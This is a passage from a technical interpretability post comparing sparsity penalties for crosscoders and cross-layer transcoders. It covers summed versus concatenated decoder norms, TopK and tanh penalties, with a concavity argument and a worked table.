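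The selection score is unlikely to explain the difference. If Delisle and Tan kept each concatenated decoder vector at length one, as in their general recipe, selecting by activation was the same as selecting by the concatenated score. That score favours exclusive latents more than the summed score in Minder and colleagues' crosscoder does, so it should have produced more of them, not fewer.

Delisle and Tan's stricter definition of an exclusive latent explains part of it. A latent with norms of 1 and 0.15 would be exclusive under Minder and colleagues' definition but not under Delisle and Tan's. This difference matters more under TopK than under the summed penalty, which sets many weak norms to zero or close to it, so that those latents count as exclusive under either definition. Under TopK, a latent keeps a small norm whenever its activation is even slightly correlated with something in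 the other input.

The data probably matter most, because chat training gives a model new tasks and a new text format. About 40% of the chat-only latents in Minder and colleagues' BatchTopK crosscoder fired mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's replies. Others fired on requests for harmful instructions, false statements by the user or questions about the model's own feelings. Representing these things is much less useful in a base model. Delisle and Tan instead used Wikipedia text to compare two layers of one model and two stages of the same training run. Features at layer 16 may also be partly predictable from layer 12.

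Their dictionaries were also smaller, with 8,192 latents compared with 73,728 in the Gemma crosscoders. A smaller dictionary has less room for rare features, and features found in only one input may often be rare.

To test whether the exclusive latents that Delisle and Tan found under the summed penalty were real, one could refit the latents' decoder vectors at the inputs where their norms were near zero, as described earlier for layers. If the refitted vectors were mostly large, the penalty had created false exclusive latents, and their absence under TopK would be an improvement. If the refitted vectors were small, TopK would have missed real differences between the inputs.

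### Penalties that level off

Another alternative keeps the penalty but makes it level off for strong activations. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained cross-layer transcoders on an 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, with the penalty

$$\lambda \sum_i \tanh(c\, f_i J_i),$$

where the sum includes the latents of all layers. They use the concatenated norm. The constant $c$ determines how soon the penalty levels off. The Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes this research, also contains a note on using a tanh penalty for ordinary autoencoders.

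When $u$ is small, $\tanh(u)$ is close to $u$, so the penalty behaves like the proportional one. When $u$ is large, $\tanh(u)$ approaches 1, so each such latent adds about $\lambda$ to the loss, regardless of how strong it is or how many layers it writes to. The penalty on strong latents is therefore close to a penalty on global L0.

This breaks the tie that the summed norm produced between one shared latent and several layer-specific ones. The reason is that tanh is concave for positive values, which means that its graph bends downwards. Let $g$ be any concave function with $g(0) = 0$, and let $u$ and $v$ be positive. The graph of $g$ lies on or above the straight line from the origin to its value at $u + v$, so

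$$g(u) \ge \frac{u}{u+v}\, g(u+v), \qquad g(v) \ge \frac{v}{u+v}\, g(u+v).$$

Adding the two gives $g(u) + g(v) \ge g(u+v)$. Now split a latent with activation $f$ and decoder norms $n_l$ into one piece per layer, each with the same activation. Applying the inequality repeatedly, and using $S \ge J$ for an increasing function $g$, gives

$$\sum_l g(c f n_l) \;\ge\; g(c f S) \;\ge\; g(c f J).$$

The left-hand side is the penalty on the separate pieces, which is the same under both norms. A merged latent therefore never has a higher penalty than its pieces, even when the norms are summed. With tanh, its penalty is strictly lower if it writes to more than one layer.

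The table shows the penalty on a feature with a strength of 1 at each of four layers, with $c = 1$ and $\lambda = 1$:

| Activation | Four layer-specific latents | One shared latent, $S$ | One shared latent, $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 1.85 | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 3.05 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 3.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At an activation of 0.1, the penalty is still nearly proportional to the activation, and merging reduces it by about half under $J$ but by only 5% under $S$. At an activation of 3, merging reduces it by 75% under both. So the choice of norm matters for weak latents and has almost no effect on strong ones.

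The reward for merging also applies to different features that tend to occur together. In the example of French text and the prediction that the next word is French, the proportional summed penalty was the same whether the two properties were kept apart or their joint occurrences had a separate latent. With tanh, the joint latent lowers the penalty under both norms. A researcher who chose $S$ to avoid such joint latents would lose most of that protection for strong latents.

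Levelling off also weakens the tendency of $S$ to remove weak layers from a latent. Under the proportional penalty with $\lambda = 1$ and an activation of 1, $S$ pulls on every nonzero decoder norm with a force of 1. Under tanh the force is

$$\frac{c f}{\cosh^2(c f S)}.$$

For the profile (3, 1, 0.2) with $c = f = 1$, this is about 0.0009 at each layer. The weakest layer would keep its norm if writing to it improved the reconstruction even slightly. Activations vary between tokens, so the average force depends mainly on tokens where the latent is only weakly active. Complete Shrinkage should still be rarer for strong latents than under a proportional penalty. No published experiment tests this for crosscoders.

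### Summed norms as a remedy for skipped steps

The concatenated norm in Anthropic's transcoder penalty prompted a proposal to replace it with the sum. Lange, Dearstyne and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, argue that cross-layer transcoders can skip intermediate steps of a computation. They built a small network with two MLP layers that computes "(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)", where XOR means that exactly one of the two inputs is true. The first layer computes the two XORs, and the second combines the results. A cross-layer transcoder reconstructed both layers perfectly without ever activating a latent at the second one. Its first-layer latents worked as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly, skipping the intermediate results that the network itself needs.

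Lange and colleagues partly blame the sparsity penalty, because the concatenated norm of a latent that writes equally strongly to $N$ layers grows only with $\sqrt{N}$. They therefore suggest summing the per-layer norms, so that the latent's penalty would grow with $N$, as it does for $N$ separate latents. They consider this the most promising experiment to try next, but had not trained any transcoders this way.

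The concavity argument limits this proposal because the penalty grows in proportion to $N$ only until it levels off. A strong latent that writes to four layers has a penalty of about 1 under either norm, compared with about 4 for separate latents (see the table). With a tanh penalty, summing the norms would therefore remove the advantage of writing to many layers for weak latents but leave most of it for strong ones.

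Hansen's trial, mentioned earlier, was a response to this post. He saw a small effect on how the active latents were spread over the layers, as one would expect if most of them were strong enough for the penalty to level off. But the spread may also have causes unrelated to the norm. *Cross-Layer TopK* includes a JumpReLU transcoder whose main sparsity penalty depends only on the number of active latents. Its average number of active latents still ranged from 1.35 at one layer to 28.49 at layer 16, which is in the part of the model that is hardest to reconstruct.

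The wider range of decoder norms in Hansen's trial made it harder to choose the constant $c$ inside the tanh. If $c$ is too large, the penalty levels off for nearly every latent and does little to weaken any of them, and if it is too small, the penalty stays almost proportional to a latent's size. A single value works best when latents are similar in size, and summing the norms spreads the sizes out. In a 36-layer transcoder, a first-layer latent can write to all 36 layers and a last-layer latent to only one. With a norm of 1 at each layer, their sizes differ by a factor of 36 under $S$ but only 6 under $J$. Hansen suggests that adding a loss term that penalises decoder norms directly might help.

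In a TopK transcoder, summing the norms would worsen the problem Lange and colleagues describe. At the same activation, the first-layer latent in this example would score 36 times as high as the last-layer latent, instead of 6 times, so latents that write past many intermediate layers would be more likely to stay active.
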